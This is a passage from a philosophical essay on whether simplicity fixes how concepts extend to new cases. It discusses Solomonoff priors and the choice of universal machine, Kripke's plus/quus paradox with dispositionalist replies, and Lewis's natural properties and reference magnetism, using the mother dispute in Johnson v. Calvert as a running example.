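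Someone could accept only approximations that have the same blind spots. Neth answers that this rules out some computable patterns in advance, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid. Someone could also say that their real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and the approximation is just a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a person or an AI system can have probabilities that no physical process could represent or act on.

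The convergence half of the dilemma was already little help with new cases. The approximation half matters more, because anyone who uses program length in practice to extend a concept must choose a time limit as well as a machine. A rule with a short but slow program may look simple under one time limit and complex under another.

### The search for a natural machine

This would matter less if some universal machine were the right one. V looks rigged because somebody built it around the grue-like rule, and we would like a principle that excludes such machines.

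Müller, then a mathematician at the Technical University of Berlin, tried to find one. He noticed that his rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one by adding a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-digit string to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. To test this, he imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and its behavior from then on defines the next machine. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that share would measure how natural the machine was. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a measure that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

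The random walk among universal machines doesn't settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines in which the walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, from the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. A walk that enters at the start of the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever. Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the collection.

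Müller thinks that every other attempt will fail too, because the things that the strings describe can always be renamed. A physicist can record the state of a box of gas with the positions first or the velocities first, and the complexity of the state depends on the order. If some collection of machines has stable shares, renaming all the outputs gives another collection that has them too, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Müller proves this for his own method, but his claim that it defeats every possible method is an interpretation.

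The table of mothers contains a renaming of this kind. Flipping the last four digits of each string turns "gave birth" into "provided the egg" and vice versa. Adding this flip to the output of any universal machine produces another universal machine, on which the two extensions have swapped complexities. Flipping twice restores the original, so each machine can imitate the other with exactly the same added code. Müller's test could detect the machine with a million random digits built into it, but it cannot distinguish between these two.

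Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for his work on ideal learning agents, suggested a simpler test, which accepts a machine only if a short interpreter for it exists on some reference machine. The test could also require a short interpreter for the reference machine on the machine being tested. Leike and Hutter point out that one must still choose the reference machine.

Their own results suggest that some bad machines would also pass the test. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal prior to decide which actions will earn the most reward. For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, they construct a prior they call dogmatic. It assigns high probability to a world that is normal as long as the agent behaves in that way but never gives reward again once the agent does anything else. An agent with this prior sticks to the behavior as long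 as it expects to earn more than some small reward ε from it. It never learns that the punishment isn't real, because that world looks the same as the real one until the agent deviates. As in the grue problem, two hypotheses fit every observation so far, but here the agent's own behavior prevents the observation that would distinguish them.

The machine behind such a prior needs only about log2(1/ε) extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, or about 10 bits if ε is one thousandth. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mostly on how complex the reference machine and the prescribed behavior are, and doing nothing is simple. A requirement that interpreters be short would therefore have to be very strict to exclude this machine.

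Averaging over all universal machines instead of choosing one still requires a choice, because the result depends on the hyperprior, the probability distribution over the machines. Young (2026) studies such averages in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. He proves that each one is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine and that every Solomonoff prior is such an average, so averaging doesn't narrow the set of possible priors.

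Young's construction can also learn from a dataset. Each sequence in the dataset shifts weight toward machines on which such sequences are probable. One could give it the histories of many concepts that people have already extended, such as "marriage", "planet" and "theft", and then apply it to "mother". If people extend concepts in a regular way, the weight should move toward machines on which their usual extensions are short to describe. Young proves that the average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows, assuming that all the sequences come independently from one source. The histories of "planet" and "mother" probably don't meet that assumption. Even if they do, simplicity would then be a summary of how people have extended other concepts, which suits the evidential reading but falls well short of the measure in premise 1.

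### Sterkenburg on Occam's razor

Some people believe that Solomonoff's theory supplies the link between simplicity and truth that the evidential reading requires. The theory gives more weight to shorter programs, and its predictions provably converge to the right ones on any pattern a computer can generate, so a preference for simplicity would seem to lead to the truth. Li and Vitányi present Occam's razor as a consequence of using the universal prior in Bayes' rule.

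Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that the proof does not depend on the preference for short programs, only on the prior giving some positive weight to every hypothesis in a suitably broad class. Suppose a predictor is a weighted average of many others, one of which starts with a weight of 1/1,000. The averaging predictor's total loss, which grows as it gives lower probabilities to what actually happens, can exceed the total loss of that one by at most log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. A bound of this kind holds for any positive weights, including weights that favor a thousand grue-like rules over "green".

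He adds that program length is only one way to describe these priors. Random input from a suitable biased coin gives the same family, although a program's probability is then no longer 2^(−length). Averaging over the hypotheses in the class with any computable positive weights also gives this family, and that definition doesn't involve programs.

If a prior gives positive weight to each of infinitely many hypotheses, and the weights add up to at most 1, the weights must eventually shrink toward zero. Every such prior therefore favors some hypotheses over nearly all the rest. Calling the favored hypotheses simple can't show that the ones people find simple are more likely to be true, because a prior of this kind can favor any hypotheses someone chooses.

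Solomonoff described his prior as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg sees little value in this advice. Any method that a computer can run counts as an approximation of the ideal for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Every approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, convergence on every computable pattern. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a given method assumes and where those assumptions hold.

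A defender could accept that the theory doesn't determine which machine to use, and could choose one on grounds from outside the theory before applying it. Sterkenburg allows that such grounds may exist. His criticism also doesn't affect the constitutive reading, but that reading still needs premise 1, which the invariance theorem doesn't establish.

### Ties and averages

Under Premise 2, one fitting candidate is simplest, but program lengths are whole numbers, so exact ties are possible even after someone settles on a machine. Near-ties are a more common worry. If the shortest candidate takes 40 bits and its only rival takes 41, the Solomonoff prior gives the shortest one a probability of just 2/3. The gap must be at least 7 bits for that probability to exceed 99%. Li and Vitányi say that when two continuations have shortest programs of about the same length, the theory gives no reason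 to prefer either.

Another question is whether to use only the simplest candidate. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the disagreement to two old principles. William of Ockham advised discarding all but the simplest theory that fits, while Epicurus advised keeping every one that fits. The Solomonoff prior keeps them all and gives the simpler ones more weight.

Averaging over all the programs instead of using only the shortest makes little difference when the programs express the same rule. Müller notes that the total weight of all the programs for a finite string stays within a constant factor of the weight of the shortest one. (Sterkenburg says the match isn't quite that close for the version that predicts sequences.) When the programs express different rules, averaging can change the answer. Suppose one 40-bit candidate includes a new case and four 41-bit candidates exclude it. The four together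 have twice the weight of the shortest, so the average gives a probability of 2/3 that the case is excluded.

Averaging over candidate rules suits the evidential reading, where the probabilities are about what people meant. It fits poorly with the constitutive reading, where the simplest rule is correct by definition and there is no further fact for the probabilities to be about. A defender of the constitutive reading has to say what happens when rules tie for simplest, and the natural answer is that the concept has no definite extension in that case.

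In *Johnson v. Calvert*, averaging over rules can let the least probable one settle every new case. The earlier toy prior halves a rule's probability for each feature it mentions. If "provided the egg" counts as a feature, "gave birth" and "provided the egg" each get a weight of 1/2, and the court's rule, with three features, gets 1/8. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The two simple rules give opposite answers in all four new cases, so the court's answer prevails each time, by 5/9 to 4/9. This result depends on leaving out the rule "not B if C, otherwise A", which mentions as many features as the court's rule. Its string is 11000101, so it matches the court's 11001010 on past use and gives the opposite answer in every new case. Adding it to the list brings back the tie.

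## Kripke's paradox and the reply that addition is the simplest rule

On the evidential reading, simplicity is a sign of what people meant by a word, which assumes that they meant something in particular. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument, which he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that there is never any fact about what a person means. He attributed the argument to an imaginary skeptic and did not accept its conclusion. One reply he considered is that the ordinary account of what a person means is right because it is the simplest one that fits. He spent only a few pages on this reply and thought it rested on a misunderstanding.

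### Plus and quus

Suppose that someone has never added a number larger than 56. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, and a low one keeps the example short.) When she meets the problem 68 + 57, she works out 125. The skeptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. Perhaps the word stood for a different function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
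- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done correctly is also a correct piece of quus arithmetic, so her past use fits both functions.

The skeptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates this arithmetical fact from a fact about language, which function the speaker used "plus" to stand for, and the skeptic disputes only the second. He lets her recall everything she has ever done, said, thought and felt, and asks which part of it makes it true that she meant addition. If she still can't find a fact that does, he concludes that none exists. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains why this conclusion would also cover the present. Tomorrow the skeptic can grant her perfect recall of today and ask the same question about what she means now.

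She might answer that she learned a method. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles and then y marbles, pushes them together and counts the pile. In *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Green (2021) has the skeptic reply that perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the ordinary result for small piles and 5 for a pile built from 57 marbles or more. He can reinterpret the words in any further instruction too. A feeling or a mental picture doesn't help either, because it doesn't determine the answer to a problem she has never considered.

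Kripke also remarked in a footnote that the paradox doesn't require a new sum. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, develops the point with a function called grus. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him.) In the past, x grus y was the sum of x and y, but from now on it is always 5. Someone who has answered "112" to 56 + 56 a hundred times should now answer "5" if she meant grus by "+" all along. In the toy table of mothers, past use seemed to settle four of the eight kinds of case for good. A grus-like reading of "mother" would agree with every label people have given but reverse them all tomorrow, so a defender of simplicity has to appeal to simplicity in familiar cases as well as unfamiliar ones.

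### What an answer has to do

Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, lists four constraints that Kripke places on any fact that could answer the skeptic:

- Infinity: it determines the correct use of the word in every possible case, including cases nobody will ever meet.
- Access: the speaker has access to it in her own mind.
- Guidance: her grasp of the meaning guides her use of the word.
- Error: she can use the word wrongly as well as rightly.

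None of these is unique to arithmetic. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that if "horse" means horse, it applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and to no cow anywhere.

Kripke stressed that the fact must justify the answer "125". If she meant addition, then "125" is what she ought to say, whether or not she says it. This is the normativity problem, and philosophers disagree about how much it requires. Boghossian thinks it requires only that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. Others think that meaning must give the speaker a reason she can act on, which is closer to Lawson's Access and Guidance. A theory that sorts answers into right and wrong could satisfy Boghossian but not the others.

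### Numbers too large to add

The most natural reply is that if someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last week, she would have answered "125", so she was disposed to add rather than quadd. In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman calls this the naive response and thinks it is a good answer to quus as Kripke defined it.

The skeptic can raise the threshold, however. Reading out a number with ten billion digits, at one digit per second, takes more than 300 years. Nobody has a disposition to add two such numbers, because anyone who tried would die before reaching the end of the first. If quus agrees with addition wherever a speaker could give an answer and yields 5 everywhere else, her dispositions fit both functions, a difficulty known as the finitude problem.

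Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A glass on Earth is fragile, and that seems to include that it would break on Alpha Centauri, although no one can get it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Boghossian's answer that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine a person adding the huge numbers, we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. What she would do with that brain shows little about her dispositions now. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but nobody would say that she has the potential to be world champion.

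People can also be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry when adding is disposed to give wrong answers, and those answers would count as right if what he meant by "plus" were whatever function matched his dispositions.

Jackman grants that finitude raises a real issue but doubts that it supports skepticism. At worst, "plus" might have a definite meaning for every number people can handle and an indefinite one beyond, much as Waismann thought most empirical words do at their edges. That conclusion would be far milder than the skeptic's. It is still hard to accept for addition, since any two numbers seem to have a definite sum, however large they are.

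### The appeal to simplicity

One reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which needs a threshold and a special answer. Green gives a strong version of this reply, based on one of two views of psychological explanation that he considers. On this view, we attribute meanings to people to explain what they do, just as biologists postulate mitochondria to explain what cells do. "She means addition" and "she means quus" explain a person's past answers equally well, but a scientist would reject the second because it includes an arbitrary change at 57 that no evidence supports. Nobody requires biologists to prove from first principles that mitochondria are possible before accepting them, so it would be unfair to require such a proof for meanings.

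Kripke mentioned two objections to the appeal to simplicity but relied on neither: simplicity is relative or hard to define, and a Martian might find quus simpler than plus. The Martian case resembles Goodman's puzzle about grue, since someone who grew up with quus and a suitable counterpart to it would need a threshold to define plus.

Kripke's main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a measure of simplicity. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses when they know what each one states. The skeptic denies that "she meant plus" and "she meant quus" state any fact, and if he is right, calling one of them simpler doesn't give it any content. Kripke compared the case with electrons. Physicists can't observe electrons directly, so they use simplicity to choose among theories about them, but a being who could observe them wouldn't need to. The skeptic has already granted the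 speaker complete knowledge of her own past, so she doesn't need simplicity to infer facts about it.

Wright thought the skeptic must first show that no fact exists before he can use that conclusion to rule out a method of finding out what the fact is. Manuel Pérez Otero, a philosopher at the University of Barcelona, sides with Kripke, because the question at issue is what it is to mean addition.

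Wright seems right about the burden of proof, but this doesn't answer the skeptic's original question. If there are facts about meaning, simplicity may well be evidence that a speaker meant addition. But the skeptic asked what makes it true that she meant addition, and evidence that it is true doesn't explain that. Green would reply that the skeptic demands too much, because we can know that meanings depend on more basic facts about people and the world, as solar flares depend on physics, without being able to say how. That is a reasonable position for a defender of the evidential reading, who needs there to be a fact about what people meant but doesn't need simplicity to create that fact.

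### Knowing what one means

Wright had a different objection. Except in very unusual circumstances, people know what they mean without inferring it from the best explanation of their past use. When the speaker answers "125", she doesn't look back over her old sums, list the functions that fit them and pick the simplest. Kripke too found it bizarre to suppose that he didn't know directly whether he meant plus or quus.

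This is a strong objection to simplicity as an account of how speakers know what they mean, but it has less force as an objection to simplicity as an account of how other people find out. The teacher in the earlier classroom example doesn't need to study her own examples to know that she means "provided the egg". Her pupil has to work it out from those examples, and simplicity may be the best guide he has.

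### Simplicity as part of what makes it true

The defender can also switch to the constitutive reading. Kripke's main objection is to using simplicity as evidence for some further fact about meaning. It lapses if simplicity is part of what makes it true that she meant addition. David Lewis gave an answer of this kind in 1983, and Pérez Otero (2016), in *Respuestas disposicionalistas al problema wittgensteiniano-kripkeano sobre el significado*, builds on it. In the first of his two proposals, a person means addition by "+" if:

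1. under normal conditions, she would be inclined to answer with the sum in basic cases;
2. she doesn't believe that the operation covers only some of the natural numbers; and
3. addition is the simplest operation that extends this disposition to all the other cases.

The second condition is for people whose teachers told them that the operation stops at some large number. These people would mean the limited operation, no matter how simple addition is.

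Pérez Otero prefers the other proposal, which changes only the first condition. The disposition must now have a purpose, in the sense that a heart's purpose is to pump blood. Hearts exist partly because things built like them can pump blood. Similarly, a child's habit of answering "5" to 2 + 3 persists partly because it produced suitable answers while she was learning. He adds this requirement because he thinks what something represents depends on its history. For example, an arrow that someone painted on a cave wall can point to the exit, but an identical mark left by damp doesn't point to anything.

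Both versions address the problem that a speaker's dispositions are finite. Her dispositions have to cover only the basic cases, and the simplest extension of those cases determines the correct answers in all other cases. She can still make mistakes outside the basic cases, because her answer there may differ from the one the simplest extension gives. Within the basic cases, her settled inclinations match the correct answers, so a creature naturally inclined to say that 3 + 2 is 7 would be using "+" correctly for some other operation.

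Much therefore depends on which cases are basic. Javier González de Prado raised the example of someone who agrees with us about small sums but consistently and deliberately gives different answers for larger ones. He seems to mean a different function, yet the three conditions appear to imply that he means addition. Pérez Otero replies that the basic cases vary from person to person, and that for this man they include some of the larger sums. But Pérez Otero must also explain why those sums are not basic for someone who keeps forgetting to carry, whose answers depart from ours just as regularly. The obvious explanation is that the forgetful person is trying to add and the other man isn't, but that assumes what the account was supposed to explain. Pérez Otero concedes that he can probably explain "basic case" only through examples, not with a non-circular definition.

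### Building large sums from small steps

The school method of addition may offer a way to do without the third condition. To add 68 and 57, we add 8 and 7, write 5 and carry 1, then add 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. A table of a hundred one-digit sums and a procedure for carrying are enough to add numbers of any length. Blackburn accordingly suggested that the answer a person would accept for a huge sum is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she is disposed to use.

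The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure already means following a rule. The skeptic can ask whether the person adding was following a procedure of carrying in every column, or of carrying in the first billion columns and writing 5 after that. She has no more experience of the billionth column than of the sum as a whole. "Keep doing the same thing" is the simpler description of her habit, so choosing between the two procedures again relies on simplicity.

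Jared Warren offered a more elaborate account in 2020. On his account, a situation is normal if nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or bad air, is interfering with the person's general cognitive functioning. She means addition if, in normal situations, she is disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and if the share of other answers shrinks toward zero as she makes more attempts. The account also covers the steps of a calculation. Forgetting to carry at the seventeenth step counts as a mistake because she reliably carries there in normal situations.

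Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, answers with a function that depends on how many sums a person has attempted. It agrees with quus on her prime-numbered attempts (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and with addition on the rest. About 7.8% of the first million whole numbers are prime, and about 3.8% of the first trillion, and the share keeps falling toward zero. Someone who always gives the sum would therefore be wrong by this standard in an ever smaller share of her attempts. Warren's conditions fit this function as well as they fit addition. But a rule that mentions prime-numbered attempts is plainly more complicated than addition, so Warren's account could exclude it by adding a condition like Pérez Otero's third.

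Guardo's argument about grus supports the same conclusion. A disposition to answer "112" that doesn't specify dates has too little structure to distinguish addition from grus, and a philosopher who adds the dates begs the question against the skeptic.

Berg's more basic objection is that if a speaker's dispositions in normal situations determine what she means, it is unclear what would make any of her answers in those situations wrong. Yet Warren admits that people may still make some errors in them. Simplicity may help here as well. The defender can count a disposition as an error if it disagrees with the simplest function that fits nearly all of the speaker's dispositions. But he then has to say how many dispositions he may discount in this way.

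### Authority and normativity

If simplicity helps determine what people mean, their first-person authority about what they mean is harder to explain. People are the best authorities on what they mean unless there is special reason for doubt, but they have no such authority about the structure of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against Lewis, and it applies to any measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the speaker. Kripke imagined brain scientists discovering, to their surprise, that the simplest program compatible with a person's brain computes something other than addition. He found it hard to believe that this would show she had never meant addition.

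Pérez Otero agrees that she would still have meant addition, and denies that his account implies otherwise. Speaking as we do now, we can truly say that "plus" refers to addition. If our brains had been different, we might have used the word for something else, just as we might have called dogs "cats". This keeps the sentence "by 'plus' I mean addition" true, but perhaps only because the word "addition" would change its reference along with "plus". If the scientists' discovery were about her actual brain, she could still say the sentence truly and be wrong about which answers to large problems fit her own meaning.

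The defender could avoid this by measuring simplicity by the speaker's own standards, so that the correct extension is the one she would find simplest. Her confidence about new cases would then be much less mysterious. A Martian who had seen the same examples and found quus simpler would mean quus, which seems sensible. But this gives up the non-arbitrary measure in premise 1, and two people with identical records of past use could mean different things by the same word.

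Normativity is easier to secure in Boghossian's minimal sense, because the simplest extension includes some answers and excludes others, and so gives the word conditions of correct use. But it doesn't obviously guide anyone. A person doing a sum isn't consulting a measure of simplicity, and if asked to justify "125", she would show her working. Pérez Otero sets aside the demand for guidance. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that reasons come to an end, and that people can follow a rule without a further reason for following it as they do.

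Lawson thinks the paradox persists because Guidance and Error conflict. Guidance is most convincing to someone who feels the meaning of "plus" directing her own answer, and Error to someone watching another person forget to carry. The constitutive reading belongs to the observer's view. An observer with a full list of a speaker's dispositions and a measure of simplicity could work out what the speaker means and mark her answers, without finding anything she would recognize as her reason.

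A philosopher who finds these problems too serious can accept the skeptic's conclusion, as Wittgenstein does on Kripke's reading. Then there is no fact about what she meant, and so no intended extension of the kind the evidential reading requires. People may still say that she means addition as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough. Wright doubts that this position is coherent. Whether a statement is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, it is hard to see how there could be facts about anything else. The position also gives little help with new cases. Almost everyone agrees about 68 + 57, so a community can correct a member who answers "5". But in *Johnson v. Calvert*, competent speakers disagreed about which woman was the mother, so neither side could correct the other by pointing to what everyone says.

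## Natural properties as an objective measure of simplicity

Every measure of simplicity so far has depended on a vocabulary or a machine that somebody had to choose. The American philosopher David Lewis thought the vocabulary could come from the world. He held that some properties, which he called natural properties, mark real similarities among things, whatever language anyone speaks. A rule is simple if it has a short definition in terms of them. If this works, it provides the vocabulary that premise 1 lacked. Lewis also used the idea to answer Kripke's skeptic.

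### The length of a definition

Lewis identified a property with the set of things that have it, so on his account there is a property for every set of things. Drobňák's *Naturalness of Properties and Simplicity of Theories* (2019) gives the example of a property that belongs only to water, dogs, airplanes and revolutions. Any two things share infinitely many such properties, so sharing one doesn't make them similar. Lewis wrote that properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*).

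Sharing a natural property makes things similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being green is more natural than being grue. People who accept such rankings usually think they would hold even if intelligent life had never existed. The perfectly natural properties rank highest. Lewis expected physics to find them, and the usual examples are mass, charge and spin.

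The perfectly natural properties provide a way to rank all the others. Imagine a language whose predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties. The longer a property's shortest definition in that language, the less natural it is. As a toy version of the measure, Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, suggests counting connectives, which are words such as "and" and "not". Drobňák gives a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom, taken from the philosopher Theodore Sider:

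∃x ∃y (Ex ∧ Py ∧ Rxy)

It says that there are an electron and a proton and that the first orbits the second.

To apply this to Goodman's puzzle, suppose that "green", "blue" and "examined before t" all belong to the special language. "Green" then needs no connectives, while "grue" needs four, because it means "green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can still define "green" by a formula of the same form, but that formula doesn't count, because "grue" and "bleen" are not in the special language.

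Lewis needed such a restriction for his theory of scientific laws, as Wheeler (2016) explains in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*. Lewis held that the laws are the axioms of whichever true system best combines simplicity with information. But anyone can pack a whole system into one invented predicate, much as the earlier formula "Ξ = 0" packed a theory into one symbol. Lewis ruled this out by allowing only predicates for perfectly natural properties in the axioms.

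This settles the predicates but not the logical words. If the language has "and" and "not", then "p and q" takes one connective and "p or q" takes four, since it becomes "not (not p and not q)". If the language has "or" and "not" instead, the counts are reversed. In a language whose only connective is "not both", each takes three. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, thinks the choice among such languages is a matter of convention. Sider disagrees. He uses "structural" for "perfectly natural" and applies the distinction to logical words as well as properties, so on his view the world settles this choice too. He defends the claim that either "and" or "or" is structural, but that claim alone doesn't determine which of the two counts is right.

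### Reference magnetism

A ranking of properties doesn't by itself determine what words mean. Lewis connected the two in response to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam pointed out that there are countless ways to interpret almost any consistent theory so that it is true of almost any world with enough things in it. So if an interpretation of a language is correct as long as it makes everything in the speakers' best theory true, words have no definite reference, and an ideal theory could hardly be false.

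An interpretation can be wrong without changing the truth value of any sentence. Suppose Anna Johnson and Crispina Calvert are each other's partners, and everyone else is their own partner. Suppose also that each name refers to the partner of its usual bearer, and that "gave birth" applies to people whose partners gave birth. "Anna gave birth" is still true, because "Anna" now refers to Crispina, whose partner gave birth. If all other words change in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

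Putnam also argued that adding a further constraint on interpretation doesn't rule out perverse interpretations, because a description of the constraint is just more theory, which a perverse interpretation can make true as well. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that a correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make the sentences that describe it true.

Lewis took his own constraint from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists but was not one himself. Some classes of things are more eligible than others as referents of a word, because their boundaries follow real differences in nature. Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree. Silver things are a more eligible class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. Even grue things are somewhat eligible, since philosophers can talk about them. The correct interpretation best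 balances fitting what speakers say with assigning natural referents. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. It rules out the swap because "someone whose partner gave birth" takes longer to define than "someone who gave birth".

Reference magnetism is a constitutive view, because it holds that naturalness helps to make an interpretation correct. It differs from the simplicity proposal in how much past use it can override. Schwarz's 2004 blog post *Reference Magnetism* distinguishes weak, intermediate and strong forms. In the weak form, naturalness only breaks ties among interpretations that fit use equally well, much as the simplicity proposal does among candidates that fit past use. In the intermediate form, which Lewis described in 1984, a natural enough referent can be correct even if it fits use less well than another. Brian Weatherson has used this form to defend a simple definition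 of knowledge that conflicts with some of people's judgments. In the strong form, naturalness always outweighs fit with use.

Schwarz objects that the stronger forms conflict with how people use language. If red were so natural that every color word referred to it, "that book is blue" would mean that the book is red, even though the speaker believes it is blue and the listener comes to believe that too. This objection seems decisive against the strong form but is weaker against the intermediate form, which also gives weight to use, though Lewis never said how much.

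People who accept naturalness can disagree about how strongly it affects reference, as they do over the word "mass". Before the twentieth century, nothing in physicists' use of the word distinguished rest mass from relativistic mass, which includes kinetic energy. Williams thinks we want to say that Newton was talking about rest mass all along, the physically more interesting quantity, and that reference magnetism explains why. Lewis cited the same case in 1984 as an example of moderate indeterminacy, in which a word refers equally to two things.

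Schwarz proposes instead that naturalness matters only where speakers' use of a word makes it matter. People use "tiger" for a natural class of animals, so naturalness is one of the conditions their use imposes. On this view, naturalness can help decide *Johnson v. Calvert* only if speakers use "mother" in the same way.

Another version of the idea suits the evidential reading. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne propose only that, other things being equal, creatures are more likely to refer to natural properties than to unnatural ones. For example, if there are intelligent beings on other planets, they are far more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for three-to-five-sided figures with no side more than one and a half times as long as any other. Naturalness would then be evidence of what a word means, but it need not be part of the reason the word means it.

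### Adding and quadding

Lewis answered Kripke's skeptic in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). The naive answer is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, and quadding means doing something different. The speaker has no intention to do different things in different cases, so she intends to add. Lewis thought this answer was correct, but only for someone whose theory of properties explains why instances of adding are all alike and instances of quadding are not. He granted that adding is not perfectly natural the way charge is. But he said, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", which makes it a less eligible thing to intend.

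This doesn't require the speaker to be disposed to add huge numbers. Lewis noted that she might put her homework aside and complain that the problems were too hard.

Lewis thought beliefs and desires needed the same treatment. Suppose a woman takes good care of her health. She may want a long life, or she may want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. Combined with suitably strange beliefs, the second desire can explain her behavior just as well. Lewis concluded that behavior and evidence alone don't determine what someone thinks, and that a correct interpretation has to favor natural contents.

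Paul Boghossian objects that addition is a mathematical function, whereas natural properties are supposed to explain similarity among things and laws of nature. He sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers functions too. A defender could reply by looking for addition in the physical world. Maya Eddon has argued that some relations among quantities are perfectly natural, such as the one that holds among masses of 5, 7 and 12 kilograms because the third is the sum of the first two. If she is right, the physical world contains something with the structure of addition and, as far as anyone knows, nothing with the structure of quaddition. This reply is promising, but a defender still has to explain how a relation among masses makes a function on numbers natural.

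Another objection, from Carla Merino-Rajme, is that Lewis's account may give the right answers to sums without explaining the normativity of meaning. Pérez Otero's account is in the same position, since it separates correct answers from incorrect ones but doesn't give the person doing the sum a reason for her answer. Some critics go further and say that Lewis leaves the speaker no part in determining what she means, but this is unfair to the balancing rule, because her use of the word is one of the two things it balances. Lewis did accept the milder point that what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to, or even how that is to be settled.

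### Everyday properties in physical terms

The measure works well for hydrogen atoms, but most concepts are not about atoms. Williams says he has no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. Drobňák notes that two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are enough to define a water molecule, but a definition of being an animal would have to describe all the atoms and molecules that make up animals. In 1995 Sider raised the further worry that everyday properties have only infinitely long definitions in microphysical terms. If so, "green" and "grue" would count as equally simple.

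If the definitions are finite, length may still be a sensible way to rank close competitors. Williams suggests that when two biological theories both start from terms far from physics, the long chains of definition "cancel out", leaving a fair comparison of the theories. The obvious definition of "grue" is longer than the definition of "green" because it contains that definition in full, along with the definition of "blue" and a date.

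The same reasoning helps compare only some of the rules for "mother". The obvious definition of the California court's rule includes the full definition of giving birth, plus everything needed to describe a woman's plans. "Gave birth" is therefore simpler, and giving the court's rule a short name doesn't change that. But the definitions of "gave birth" and "provided the egg" don't have to contain each other. Giving birth requires that an embryo develop in a woman's body and leave it, while providing the egg requires that a cell from her body become part of the embryo. Both definitions include the same parts about women, cells and children, so which one is simpler depends on the other details of a physical description that nobody has written.

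A defender could say that one definition is shorter, even if nobody can tell which. If nothing else separated the two rules, then on the constitutive reading the definition with fewer symbols would determine who the mother was. Drobňák doubts that the measure applies in the social sciences at all, and applying it to a legal category such as "natural mother" seems doubtful for the same reason.

### Shoes as sets of numbers

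Very long definitions also create a more surprising problem. Williams argued in 2007 that Lewis's rule can select the wrong interpretation outright if the world is complex enough and our language is simple enough.

The argument uses a result from logic. If a program can list the sentences that speakers accept, and those sentences are consistent, then there is an interpretation on which they are all about numbers and all true. On this interpretation, each predicate refers to a set of numbers defined by a formula of arithmetic. Each formula consists of a shared part, which describes the list of accepted sentences, and a short label for the predicate, so its length depends on how briefly the list can be described, not on how complicated shoes are. If a physical definition of "shoe" is longer than the arithmetical one, and the same goes for most other words, then the arithmetical interpretation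 fits use just as well and has more natural referents, so "shoe" would refer to a set of numbers.

The argument requires that arithmetic have a short definition in the special language, and a defender could deny this. But that would be awkward for anyone who has answered Boghossian by claiming that addition is highly natural.

A better reply is that use includes more than what speakers accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory in Lewis's papers on Putnam as a toy version of his real one, which has three stages. The real theory begins with what people believe and want, then uses conventions to assign truth conditions to whole sentences, and only then assigns referents to words. By convention, English speakers say "it is raining" only when they believe that it is. A truth about numbers holds in all weather, so it has the wrong truth conditions for that sentence. This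 rules out the arithmetical interpretation in its plainest form. It also answers a related objection, that people on Earth might be talking about a distant planet that happens to match their theory of Earth better than Earth does. But swaps such as the one between Anna and Crispina preserve the truth conditions of every sentence, so the last stage still needs naturalness or something like it to exclude them.

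### Whether Lewis believed in reference magnetism

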